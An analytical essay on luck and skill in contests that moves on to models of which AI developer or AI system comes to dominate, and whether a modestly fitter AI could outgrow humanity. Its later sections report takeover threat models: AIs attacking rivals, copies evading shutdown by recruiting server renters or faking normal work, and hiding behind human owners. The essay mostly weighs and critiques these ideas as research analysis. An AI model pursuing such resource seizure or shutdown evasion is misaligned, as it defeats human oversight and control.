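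A larger contest gives the most skilled person more close rivals. If skill scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, about 20 of 1,000 participants, or 2,000 of 100,000, are within two points of the top. At least one of the 2,000 will almost certainly have a luck score close to the maximum. InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* quotes Frank's explanation that almost everything has to go right for the winner of a large contest.

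The winner is still highly skilled. If both scores run from 0 to 100, luck can add at most two points, so nobody much more than two points below the most skilled participant can win. Winning is therefore excellent evidence that someone is close to the best, though poor evidence that they are the very best.

When other factors matter more, the winner can be further from the top in ability. In a toy model in *Why the tails come apart*, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and follow bell curves. The richest person in a million is then about 4.9 standard deviations above average in wealth, but only about 3.4 in intelligence. Roughly 300 of the million are more intelligent than the richest person.

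### When the very top is less able than the next rank

In that toy model, a richer person is always more intelligent on average, so it still makes sense to prefer the most successful. But Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that the very top performers can have lower expected ability than those just below them. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now describes their simulation, which has five million players and 50 rounds. Players differ in skill and in how strongly each result depends on earlier ones.

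In a simpler version, half of all players are strong, with a 60% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. For half of the players in each group, all 50 rounds are independent. For the other half, every later round repeats the first result. A player with 35 successes must have played independent rounds, and has a 99.97% chance of being strong. A player with 50 successes almost certainly succeeded in the first round and then repeated that result, and has a 60% chance of being strong.

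This reversal occurs only if the strength of feedback varies between cases and the observer does not know how strong it is in a given case. An extreme result then suggests that feedback was strong, which makes the result a less reliable sign of ability. This mechanism does not apply if everyone knows that feedback in an industry is strong.

Denrell and Liu (2021) show in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that more success can indicate less ability in the middle of the range. When feedback is strong, a good product ends with a very high share if it gets an early lead and a fairly low one if it doesn't. A poor product ends with a middling share if it gets an early lead and a tiny one otherwise. A middling share therefore suggests a poor product that got an early lead. They find this pattern in action and adventure films, whose average viewer ratings first rise with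 sales, then fall, then rise again. They find no such dip for dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas. The film evidence is only suggestive, because a film that opens widely may also attract more people who are unlikely to enjoy it.

Even without feedback, extreme success can also be uninformative about skill if luck is long-tailed. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) gives an example in which firms have a skill of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. The table shows the chance that a firm has high skill, given its performance, when luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and when it follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which huge values are much more common.

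| Firm's performance | Bell curve | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50.5% |

To reach a performance of 10, an unskilled firm needs ten units of luck and a skilled one needs nine. If luck follows a bell curve, ten units are vastly less likely than nine, but with the long tail the two are almost equally likely.

Denrell and colleagues then simulated a market of 50 firms in which new entrants replaced the worst 10% each period. Each firm kept the same luck for life. With long-tailed luck, the proportion of skilled firms rose at first, then fell back to nearly 50% after 100 periods, because only firms with enormous luck survived that long. The proportion kept rising with bell-curve luck, and also with long-tailed luck if firms drew new luck each period, because each period then tested skill separately. Long survival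 is therefore a misleading sign of skill only when luck is both long-tailed and lasting.

Denrell, Liu and Maslach show in *Underdogs and one-hit wonders* (2023) that success after an initial failure can indicate more ability than two successes. Suppose an able person has a 50% chance of succeeding at first and a less able person has a 40% chance. After an early success, either has a 90% chance of succeeding again. After an early failure, the able person has a 40% chance of succeeding and the less able person has a 10% chance. If the two types are equally common, someone with two successes has a 56% chance of being able, while someone who failed and then succeeded has a 77% chance.

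### The "Talent versus Luck" simulation

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) concludes that the most talented people almost never reach the highest levels of success. It simulates 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital, and talent follows a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events move around a map at random, and every six months a person may meet one. An unlucky event halves the person's capital, whatever their talent. A lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to their talent, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

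In one run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune was 40,960 units, which went to someone with a talent of 0.60.

These results follow largely from the model's rules. A lucky event multiplies expected capital by 1.6 for someone of average talent and by 1.8 for someone two standard deviations above average. People in the single run met an average of 1.35 lucky events, over which the extra talent raises expected capital by about 17%. One more successful lucky event doubles capital. In the model, talent doesn't protect against unlucky events or bring more lucky ones, although able people in real careers may avoid some setbacks and find more opportunities. Talent matters more for people who happen to meet many lucky events, and the most talented people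 ended with an average of 63 units of capital, compared with 33 for people of about average talent.

Pluchino and colleagues also misinterpret one of their results. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talent followed a bell curve with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.09. They argue that if talent were the main cause of success, the chance of winning would keep rising with talent, and they take the curve's fall above 0.667 as proof that luck matters more. But the curve falls because very talented people are rare. Dividing it by the talent curve for the whole population corrects for this and shows that someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish first as someone with 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that a talented person has the better chance.

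In this model, finishing first among 1,000 people indicates a talent about two thirds of a standard deviation above average. Other rules give talent a larger role. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) simulates a game in which players follow different strategies and luck comes from dice rolls. Winners usually had better rolls than losers, but players with better strategies depended less on luck, and some stayed successful through very long periods of bad rolls.

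Pluchino and colleagues used their model to argue against giving research funds to those who are already successful. Giving everyone one unit every five years raised the proportion of highly talented people who ended above their starting capital from 32% to 69%. Giving five units to the richest quarter cost more in total and raised it only to 41%. But this measure favours spreading money thinly. In the single run, about 16% of people met no events, so they ended with the 10 units they started with and did not count as successful. One extra unit would have made them count. The measure also doesn't show whether the money produced better research.

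### Why an employer might favour early winners

Favouring past winners can help an organisation find the better candidate. Meyer (1991), in *Learning from Coarse Information*, studies an employer who must promote one of two workers and sees only who won each contest between them, not by how much. She shows that the employer should give the leader a head start in the final contest.

Suppose an employer holds two contests and promotes whoever wins the second. If both contests are fair, the first result has no effect on the decision, so the employer wastes what it shows about ability. If the winner of the first contest gets a head start in the second, the loser has to outperform them by a clear margin to be promoted, which is better evidence of ability than a narrow win.

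Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022), in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, give the chance that the abler worker gets the promotion. Let h be the difference in ability, β the head start, and G(z) the probability that the difference in luck is below z. The abler worker wins the first contest with probability G(h), so the chance of promotion is

G(h) × G(h + β) + (1 − G(h)) × G(h − β).

Suppose the difference in luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and h is 0.5. The employer promotes the abler worker 69% of the time without a head start and 74% of the time with the best head start, about 0.8. An employer who could see the exact margins in both contests would be right 76% of the time.

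The best head start stays near 0.8 even when the workers hardly differ in ability. The first result is then almost pure luck, but so is a narrow win in the second contest, and the best head start balances the two. If h is only 0.05, the first winner gets the promotion 79% of the time. The employer is right to use the head start because it raises the chance of promoting the more able worker from 52.0% to 52.6%, but the promotion still reveals almost nothing about ability.

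Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, prove more generally that the best selection process gives early luck a lasting effect, even when luck affects results far more than ability does. If luck follows a bell curve or has thinner tails, early luck also matters more than late luck. With a bell curve and nearly equal workers, someone who is lucky first and unlucky second is about 35% more likely to be promoted than someone who is unlucky first and lucky second. If the workers have some idea which of them is abler, the likely better one works harder in the first contest, so the first result is more informative and the best head start for its winner is larger.

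If one worker has a known advantage in the first contest, such as a privileged background, a win by that worker is weaker evidence of ability and justifies a smaller head start in the next one. Drugov and colleagues find that adjusting for this improves selection and also makes the original advantage less lasting, provided the workers don't differ too much.

Employers may also favour early winners for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard* (1992), Meyer considers two identical employees, so early success reflects only luck and effort, and getting ahead does not show greater ability. Giving the first winner a head start in the second contest still benefits the employer, because both employees work harder in the first contest to get it, and this outweighs the loss of effort in the second.

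The case for favouring early winners to select the best applies when the employer has few results to judge by and can choose the size of the head start. It does not extend to a long contest in which no one controls how much earlier wins affect later ones. In such a contest, a count of wins would identify the better competitor far more reliably if earlier wins had no effect.

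## Which of several growing AI systems ends up dominant

AI developers spend much of what they earn and raise on chips, staff and research, which help them earn and raise more. An AI system that controlled its own resources could grow in the same way. When growth compounds like this, luck multiplies a competitor's size, as in Gibrat's model of firms.

### Noisy growth

Suppose two developers start with equal resources, but one typically grows faster. Let δ be the gap between their average yearly growth rates, measured in logarithms. If δ is 5%, the ratio of the faster developer's resources to the slower one's typically rises by about 5% a year. Let σ be the random variation in each developer's growth over a year, and let c be the correlation between their luck, which is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if they always share it.

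After t years, the logarithm of the ratio has an average of δt and a variance of 2σ²(1 − c)t. Both developers' luck affects the ratio, which explains the 2, and the luck they share cancels out, which explains the 1 − c. The chance that the faster grower leads is therefore

Φ(δ√t / (σ√(2(1 − c)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses δ = 5% and σ = 20%.

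| Years of growth | Unrelated luck (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 62% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| 30 | 83% | 91% | 99.9% |

The faster-growing system takes 32 years to reach an 84% chance of leading if the systems' luck is uncorrelated, but only about three years if the correlation, c, is 0.9.

Developers share luck when they depend on the same things. A shortage at one chip manufacturer slows all its customers, a published idea helps everyone who reads it, and a failure at a shared supplier of computing power or data hurts all its clients. A failed training run, a lawsuit or the loss of a research team usually affects only one developer.

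Shared luck makes the faster grower more likely to lead but doesn't make the typical lead larger. In the median run, the faster grower needs 44 years to hold 90% of the two developers' resources, whatever the value of c. Shared luck also protects an incumbent. If the faster grower starts with half its rival's resources, it leads after five years in 24% of runs when the two developers' luck is unrelated, but in only 1.3% when c is 0.9.

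A growth gap of five percentage points is usually much larger than a 5% edge. A developer with r = 1.05 has a five-point gap only if its rival's resources multiply by about 2.7 every year. In the earlier example of Gibrat's model, where firms typically grew by 10% a year, a 5% edge was a gap of only about half a point.

Having more rivals also makes the fastest grower less likely to lead. Against nine rivals that all grow five points slower, with unrelated luck, it leads after 32 years in 48% of runs, compared with 10% if it had no advantage. In the other 52%, one of the slower developers leads.

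### Changes of leader

In this model, the chance that the lead will change hands again is exactly twice the chance that the slower grower leads now. After ten years, the chance of another change is 58% with unrelated luck and 8% when c is 0.9. The last change comes after 32 years on average with unrelated luck and after about three when c is 0.9. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, the average wait for the last tie can be infinite.

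Changes at the top of a public ranking can be misleading about which developer is ahead, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, and one is always three months ahead. If each releases a model once a year, six months apart, every release takes first place. The ranking changes twice a year, even though the same developer is always ahead. A developer that stops releasing its best models can also be well ahead without appearing in the ranking.

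### When a lead shrinks or feeds on itself

In the model so far, the size of a lead has not affected whether it grows. But a lead tends to shrink if rivals can copy the leader, and to widen if the leader can use its better technology to make further progress. We can represent both cases by adding λ times the current gap to the yearly change in that gap, where the gap is again a logarithm. λ is negative when leads tend to shrink and positive when they tend to widen.

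From an equal start, the faster grower's long-run chance of leading is

Φ(δ / (σ√((1 − c)|λ|))).

The next table uses the same δ and σ as before, with unrelated luck.

| λ | What happens to a lead | Long-run chance that the faster grower leads |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | Its average settles at a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 | 75% |
| 0 | The ratio grows at a steady average rate | Tends to 100% |
| 0.14 | It widens ever faster | 75% |
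| 0.5 | It widens ever faster | 64% |

When leads fade, the faster grower is ahead 75% of the time, but neither side's lead lasts. When leads reinforce themselves, the faster grower wins 75% of the contests permanently, and the slower grower wins the rest permanently. Stronger feedback makes the outcome depend more on early luck and on any head start. At λ = 0.5, a five-point growth advantage can typically make up for a rival's head start of at most about 10%, compared with about 43% at λ = 0.14.

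### Can the leader keep its discoveries?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that one AI project could pull far ahead even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo estimates that if AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI would become able to take over the world.

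He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. No nation ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, but if progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent. He doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, because people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

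Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the common objection that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more.

How far the leading project gets ahead depends on how many innovations stay secret. Suppose the leader makes 10.5 innovations a year, its closest rival makes 10, and none are public. Six years after an equal start, the leader has 63 and the rival has 60, so the rival is 0.3 years behind. If both also receive 90 public innovations a year, the leader is still three innovations ahead, but the rival now gains 100 a year, so it is only 11 days behind. A small edge therefore produces a lead long enough for dominance only if projects keep most of their discoveries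 secret or the leader starts well ahead. Kokotajlo assumes the leader starts well ahead, since he considers a gap of about a year normal for technology projects.

Trade also makes it hard to outgrow everyone else. Suppose a trade creates two units of value, split equally between the two sides. A developer with 10 units grows by 10%, while the rest of the world, with 990 units, grows by 0.1%. If each side had 500 units, both would grow by 0.2%. Trade on these terms helps a small developer catch up but cannot keep a large one growing faster than its partners. A developer that refuses to trade gives up income it could have spent on growth.

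This argument is weaker if the leader can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, or if it can demand most of the gains. Kokotajlo expects investors, parent companies or governments to fund leading projects for several years, so they may not need to sell much. He acknowledges that Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thinks an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. Rivals could form a coalition and share their research, but he expects this to be difficult and points out that a successful coalition could itself become the dominant project.

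His case rests on analogies, and he says he isn't very confident in it. The claim about leaks is the most doubtful part, because AI could make spying easier as well as speed up research.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, works out when a temporary lead in AI would fade and when it would become self-reinforcing. A leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their technology, in how widely they deploy AI and in how much hardware they have. AI can replace human labour completely, and it always does what its operators intend. After an initial head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

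- technology gap: λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- deployment gap: ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap
- hardware gap: μ × income gap + λ_h × hardware gap.

The gaps are logarithms. Each gap has its own λ term, which works as in the previous model. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ how strongly better technology increases deployment, and μ how strongly higher income increases hardware. If the deployment gap becomes larger than the hardware gap, a shortage of hardware slows deployment and limits learning.

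When hardware is plentiful, leads fade only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Here λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which a technology lead and a deployment lead would grow on their own, and β and ρ measure how strongly each lead adds to the other. Suppose each lead would shrink by 20% a year on its own. Then λₓλ_z is 0.04, so both leads keep growing if β and ρ are both above 0.2. An AI system can therefore become dominant without improving itself.

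When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, a different loop can keep the leader ahead. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider deployment and more learning. The loop widens leads if βμ is greater than λₓ(λ_h + μ). If technology and hardware leads each shrink by 20% a year and μ is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with spending about 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, β only has to exceed 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, but the highest value in the study is 1.

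Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. Leads faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. With fast-moving capital, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached this gap from 46% to 62%. The longer head start hardly changed the share in which leads faded, because the feedback terms determine whether a lead grows, while the head start mainly affects how large it becomes by a given date.

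These proportions depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, from −0.30 to 0.50, and are not forecasts. Five eighths of that range is positive, and any positive value makes leads grow in this model. About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λₓ, and 1,942 of them reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so.

The main question is therefore whether a lead in AI technology helps the leader pull further ahead, and Sytsma's evidence for this is indirect. He bases the upper limit of 0.5 on estimates by Eth and Davidson that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for a bloc's overall technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after others imitate it. On these assumptions, the leader's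 technology gap would widen by about 0.5 a year.

But this figure describes a constant growth advantage, like δ, not a feedback term. With a constant advantage of 0.5, the gap widens by the same amount every year. With λₓ = 0.5, it widens each year by roughly half its current size, so a tiny lead grows slowly at first and a large one grows very fast. The estimates are therefore weaker evidence that small leads are unstable than that a developer with automated research would grow faster.

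Even strong feedback in AI research might not help the leader more than its rivals. If developers publish their methods or sell research tools to one another, AI may speed up everyone's progress without widening the gaps. To estimate λₓ, researchers would have to test whether being ahead raises a developer's later rate of progress relative to its rivals', after controlling for spending and staff.

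The model also leaves out randomness in innovation, so the bloc that starts ahead stays ahead whenever leads grow. With noise of the size assumed earlier, a bloc that starts level and has a five-point growth advantage would win only 64% of contests at λ = 0.5. The slower-growing bloc could easily end up with a permanent lead of 100 to one.

Followers can sometimes prevent such a gap. Sytsma simulated a policy that restricts the leader's chips and hardware investment and slows its research, starting once the leader's income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, the policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases where technology was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% of cases where it was. Intervening earlier generally worked better.

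### When rivals can attack

A developer may also become dominant by disabling its competitors before they grow. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI would survive or several. They consider AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing its defence once it has developed far enough. The first AI ends up alone if

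attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI starts to develop. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3, both survive. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, only the first does. The time an AI needs to develop doesn't matter, provided that it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

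Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a single survivor is fairly likely. In cybersecurity, attackers have an advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness the defender missed. They add that the advantage may shift to defenders when both sides invest more, because a defender can then find and fix most of its weaknesses.

This result also depends on several strong assumptions. There are only two AIs, they know which came first, they act only once, and they can't make a deal. An attack succeeds if and only if the target hasn't finished its defence. In later versions of the model, the AIs also weigh the costs and benefits of attacking. An AI that isn't sure it came first then has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be ready to attack before it is.

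The more rivals an AI has to defeat, the less likely it is to end up as the only survivor. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, it would defeat all ten only about 35% of the time. But rivals that run on the same chips and software may share weaknesses, so one method of attack could work against many of them. Common suppliers would then make it easier for one AI to eliminate the rest, though they also make each AI's growth depend less on its own luck.

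New rivals can also give an AI a reason to attack before it is ready. Suppose an AI's attack has a 1% chance of success today, and the AI must then win a contest in which every surviving AI has an equal chance. If the attack's chance of success doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by 50%, the AI should wait, because its overall chance will reach 5.6% after six years. If the number of AIs doubles every year while the attack's chance of success grows by only 50%, the AI should attack at once, because its overall chance falls by a quarter each year. Slow growers may therefore start fights that they will almost certainly lose, unless they can agree not to fight or can slow their rivals' growth.

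In the simplest model, the AI that came first survives, even if another would have grown faster. If a lucky training run put the first AI a few weeks ahead, a more capable one could be eliminated before its ability had any effect.

### Language-model agents in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied a contest in which AI agents survive by making a profit. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each round, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem.

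Agents started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a small piece of text) an agent produced, so an agent made a profit only if it used fewer than 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the language model that altered the prompts knew the market's rules.

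A third, neutral condition had no money. After each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements received altered copies of randomly chosen prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Fines for errors | Charge per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
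| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original agents with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the most successful original agent | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy also seemed to rise in the neutral condition, though the change was not statistically significant. Part of the rise under fines may therefore have come from how the model rewrote prompts, not from selection. But final accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower when agents paid for tokens.

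The neutral condition, in which no agent had any advantage, also measures how much dominance chance alone can produce. By the last round, the descendants of one original agent made up 32% of the population on average. As in the Moran process, chance would eventually leave only one agent's descendants, but by a rough calculation this would take about 190 rounds. When agents paid for tokens, it happened within 25 rounds in eight of the ten runs. Agents left at almost the same rate in both conditions, so faster turnover doesn't explain the difference.

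The agents that took over were fitter in the sense used here, because they lost less money, but they were much worse at arithmetic. Agents that reason at length tend to be more accurate but use more tokens, so a market that charged only for tokens removed the accurate ones. Pilgrim and colleagues warn that selection for one trait can change other traits that have no price.

The experiment shows that these markets repeatedly favoured the same kind of agent, but not that the same individual agent would win again, because each run started with newly altered prompts. Profit per round also reflected an agent's whole record, so good early results could help a prompt spread before its real quality was clear. To separate this luck from fitness, researchers would need to start several runs with the same 20 prompts and see whether the same one takes over each time.

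## What a modest edge does for an AI that starts from behind

An AI that competes with people, rather than with other AI systems, would start far behind, because people hold nearly all the money, land, hardware and weapons. The argument that a slightly more capable AI would still come to dominate has four premises:

1. At equal resources, it wins more than its share of contests.
2. Its winnings help it win again.
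3. It takes part in enough contests for its edge to outweigh chance.
4. Nothing pushes back harder as it grows.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that even a small lead could become insurmountable once AI systems do the research that improves them. This doctrine concerns whoever is already ahead, rather than an AI that starts from behind.

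Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs that start from behind could defeat humanity with merely human-level skills if they worked together, because they could come to outnumber people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and buy hardware to run more copies.

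In the models, cheap copying counts as fitness because it lets an AI gain faster than a person with the same holdings, so Karnofsky's AIs don't need an edge at any particular task. An AI that is 5% better than a person at every task could have a fitness ratio of 10 if copies cost little, or below 1 if it had to pay people a lot for electricity and computing.

### People with AI tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that such an AI would have to beat people who also use AI. They say people could counter systems that pursue strategies over years with systems that produce work someone can check on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Suppose an autonomous AI is twice as fit as people without AI, but AI tools make people 90% fitter. The fitness ratio then falls from 2 to 2/1.9, or about 1.05.

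Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with long-term strategy, because chaotic systems become unpredictable beyond some point, however clever the forecaster. They cite Swedish army test scores for men, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence, because pay depends on much besides good planning. In the same data, heads of large firms scored higher than heads of small ones, as we would expect if intelligence did help.

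A 5% edge is also tiny compared with the leads discussed in arguments about takeover. Kokotajlo compares the fighting strength of nations using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and treats a lead of 400 points, or odds of about ten to one, as enough to take over the world. A 5% edge at equal resources is worth about eight points.

### The starting deficit

Suppose people hold 100 times as much as the AI, and both sides' holdings compound. By the time people's holdings have multiplied by G, the AI's have multiplied by G^r on average. It draws level when G^(r−1) = 100, which gives

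G = 100^(1/(r−1)).

| Fitness ratio r | Growth in people's holdings before the AI draws level | Time if people's holdings double every year | Time if they grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10⁴⁰-fold | 133 years | 3,100 years |
| 1.5 | 10,000-fold | 13 years | 310 years |
| 2 | 100-fold | 6.6 years | 156 years |
| 10 | 1.7-fold | 9 months | 17 years |

With a 5% edge, the AI would catch up only after a physically implausible amount of growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all the sun's energy might raise output a billionfold. If growth stopped there, the AI would need an edge of at least 22% to catch up. Even if people held only ten times as much as the AI, their holdings would have to multiply 10²⁰-fold before a 5% edge closed the gap.

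A much larger edge could close the gap quickly. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the rest stood still, the company would overtake it in nine months by doubling its capital monthly, or in nine years by doubling it yearly. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, though faster doubling is more plausible according to a later note. If everyone else grew by 3% a year, annual doubling would correspond to a fitness ratio of about 23.

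The calculation also assumes that the AI keeps what it wins. An AI that works for a company normally earns money for the company, which adds to people's holdings. If an independent AI with a 5% edge had to give people 5% of its gains in return for hosting, its fitness ratio would fall to 1.05 × 0.95, or just under 1, and on average it would never catch up.

### Small stakes and all-or-nothing contests

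If total resources are fixed, the takeover formula for the Moran process applies. Suppose each contest moves one stake from the loser to the winner, and the AI has a 51.2% chance of winning each contest. The table gives its chance of eventually winning all the resources.

| AI's share at the start | 100 stakes in total | 1,000 stakes | 10,000 stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

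Dividing the same resources into smaller stakes helps the better side, which can then survive more bad luck. But it also takes more contests to settle the outcome. If an AI starts with 10% of 1,000 stakes, this takes about 37,000 contests on average.

Luck matters more in all-or-nothing contests. If an AI with 1% of all resources bet everything it had each time, and people matched the bet, it would have to win six times in a row to reach 64%, which has a probability of 1.8%. Sales and job applications are usually small contests, while a war could decide everything at once.

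The formula favors the AI by assuming that people's greater resources don't help them win individual contests. A side with 99% of the money can often outspend its opponent on lawyers, advertising or weapons.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Luck averages out across a million copies of an AI only if the copies make different mistakes, because otherwise their contests are not independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 questions that require rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models. When two copies of the same model answered the same question, their errors had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. With that correlation, N copies are worth

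N/(1 + 0.906(N − 1))

independent ones, which is about 1.1 for 30 copies and hardly rises however many more take part.

Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but did not reduce the error they shared.

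When an AI's copies all make the same mistakes, their small stakes act as one large stake. Suppose an AI has ten of 1,000 stakes and assigns a copy to each. If the copies win and lose independently, the AI has a 39% chance of taking everything. If all ten always win or lose together, the AI effectively has one stake out of 100, and its chance falls to 5%.

Copies that work on unrelated problems can still average out much of their luck, because the shared error differs from one question to the next. The number of separate judgements therefore matters more than the number of copies. The models in this test had only 3 to 72 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

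Mixing different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had developed them.

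People may make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At a correlation of 0.2, 30 people are equivalent to about 4.4 independent forecasters.

However, the measure exaggerates how similarly the models reason. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss each outcome by the same amount. All three models were less accurate than the human crowd, but they are older than current models. If people rely on AI advisers that resemble their AI competitor, some mistakes will harm both sides and leave their relative positions unchanged.

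### When people push back

Resistance can easily cancel a modest edge. If it reduces the AI's edge by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point of resources the AI holds, a 5% edge disappears when the AI holds half of all resources, so its share tends to stop there. With the same resistance, an AI twice as fit as people would still have a 90% edge when it held nearly everything.

People may form a coalition against the AI, but history doesn't show that coalitions always grow with the threat. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over five centuries, European states often allied against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much less frequent, and they became fewer and smaller when global power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers were more interested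 in markets than in territory.

An AI that traded profitably and seized nothing might also attract allies. The comparison with a leading navy is loose, though, because the AI would run on computers that its rivals owned.

Potential allies would also have to consider what happens after they win. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal resources, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this have a reason to oppose the first bloc, unless they share a strong ideology or can make binding promises.

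People can also withdraw the AI's access to computers, money or customers, and a slow climb gives them more time to do so. Suppose people's holdings double every year, and each year there is a 2% chance that they shut the AI down for good. An AI that starts 100-fold behind has an 87% chance of surviving until it would typically draw level if its fitness ratio is 2, but a 7% chance if it has a 5% edge.

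Withdrawal works only if people keep enforcing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that operators may expand a system's role, and that some deployments may let it get more resources, so its limits at launch are only partial evidence of what they will be later. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs could avoid shutdown by recruiting people to rent servers for them, or by faking normal work on a company's computers. He acknowledges that the details are speculative. Paying helpers and hiding would also slow the AI's growth, and a 5% edge leaves little room for that.

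Competition law restricts dominant firms most, and Forethought expects that a government would have strong security reasons to intervene if one company began to outgrow the world. But property law can protect an AI's gains. Karnofsky points out that if human allies officially owned an AI's base, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger and respond.

### Would the AI choose steep feedback?

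An AI that starts from behind would usually lose if feedback is stronger than proportional. Forethought models economies whose growth rates rise in proportion to their output, which corresponds to a feedback exponent γ of 2. In that model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest if the other countries trade with one another. With the same exponent, an AI with a hundredth of people's holdings would have to be more than 100 times as fit as people to outgrow them.

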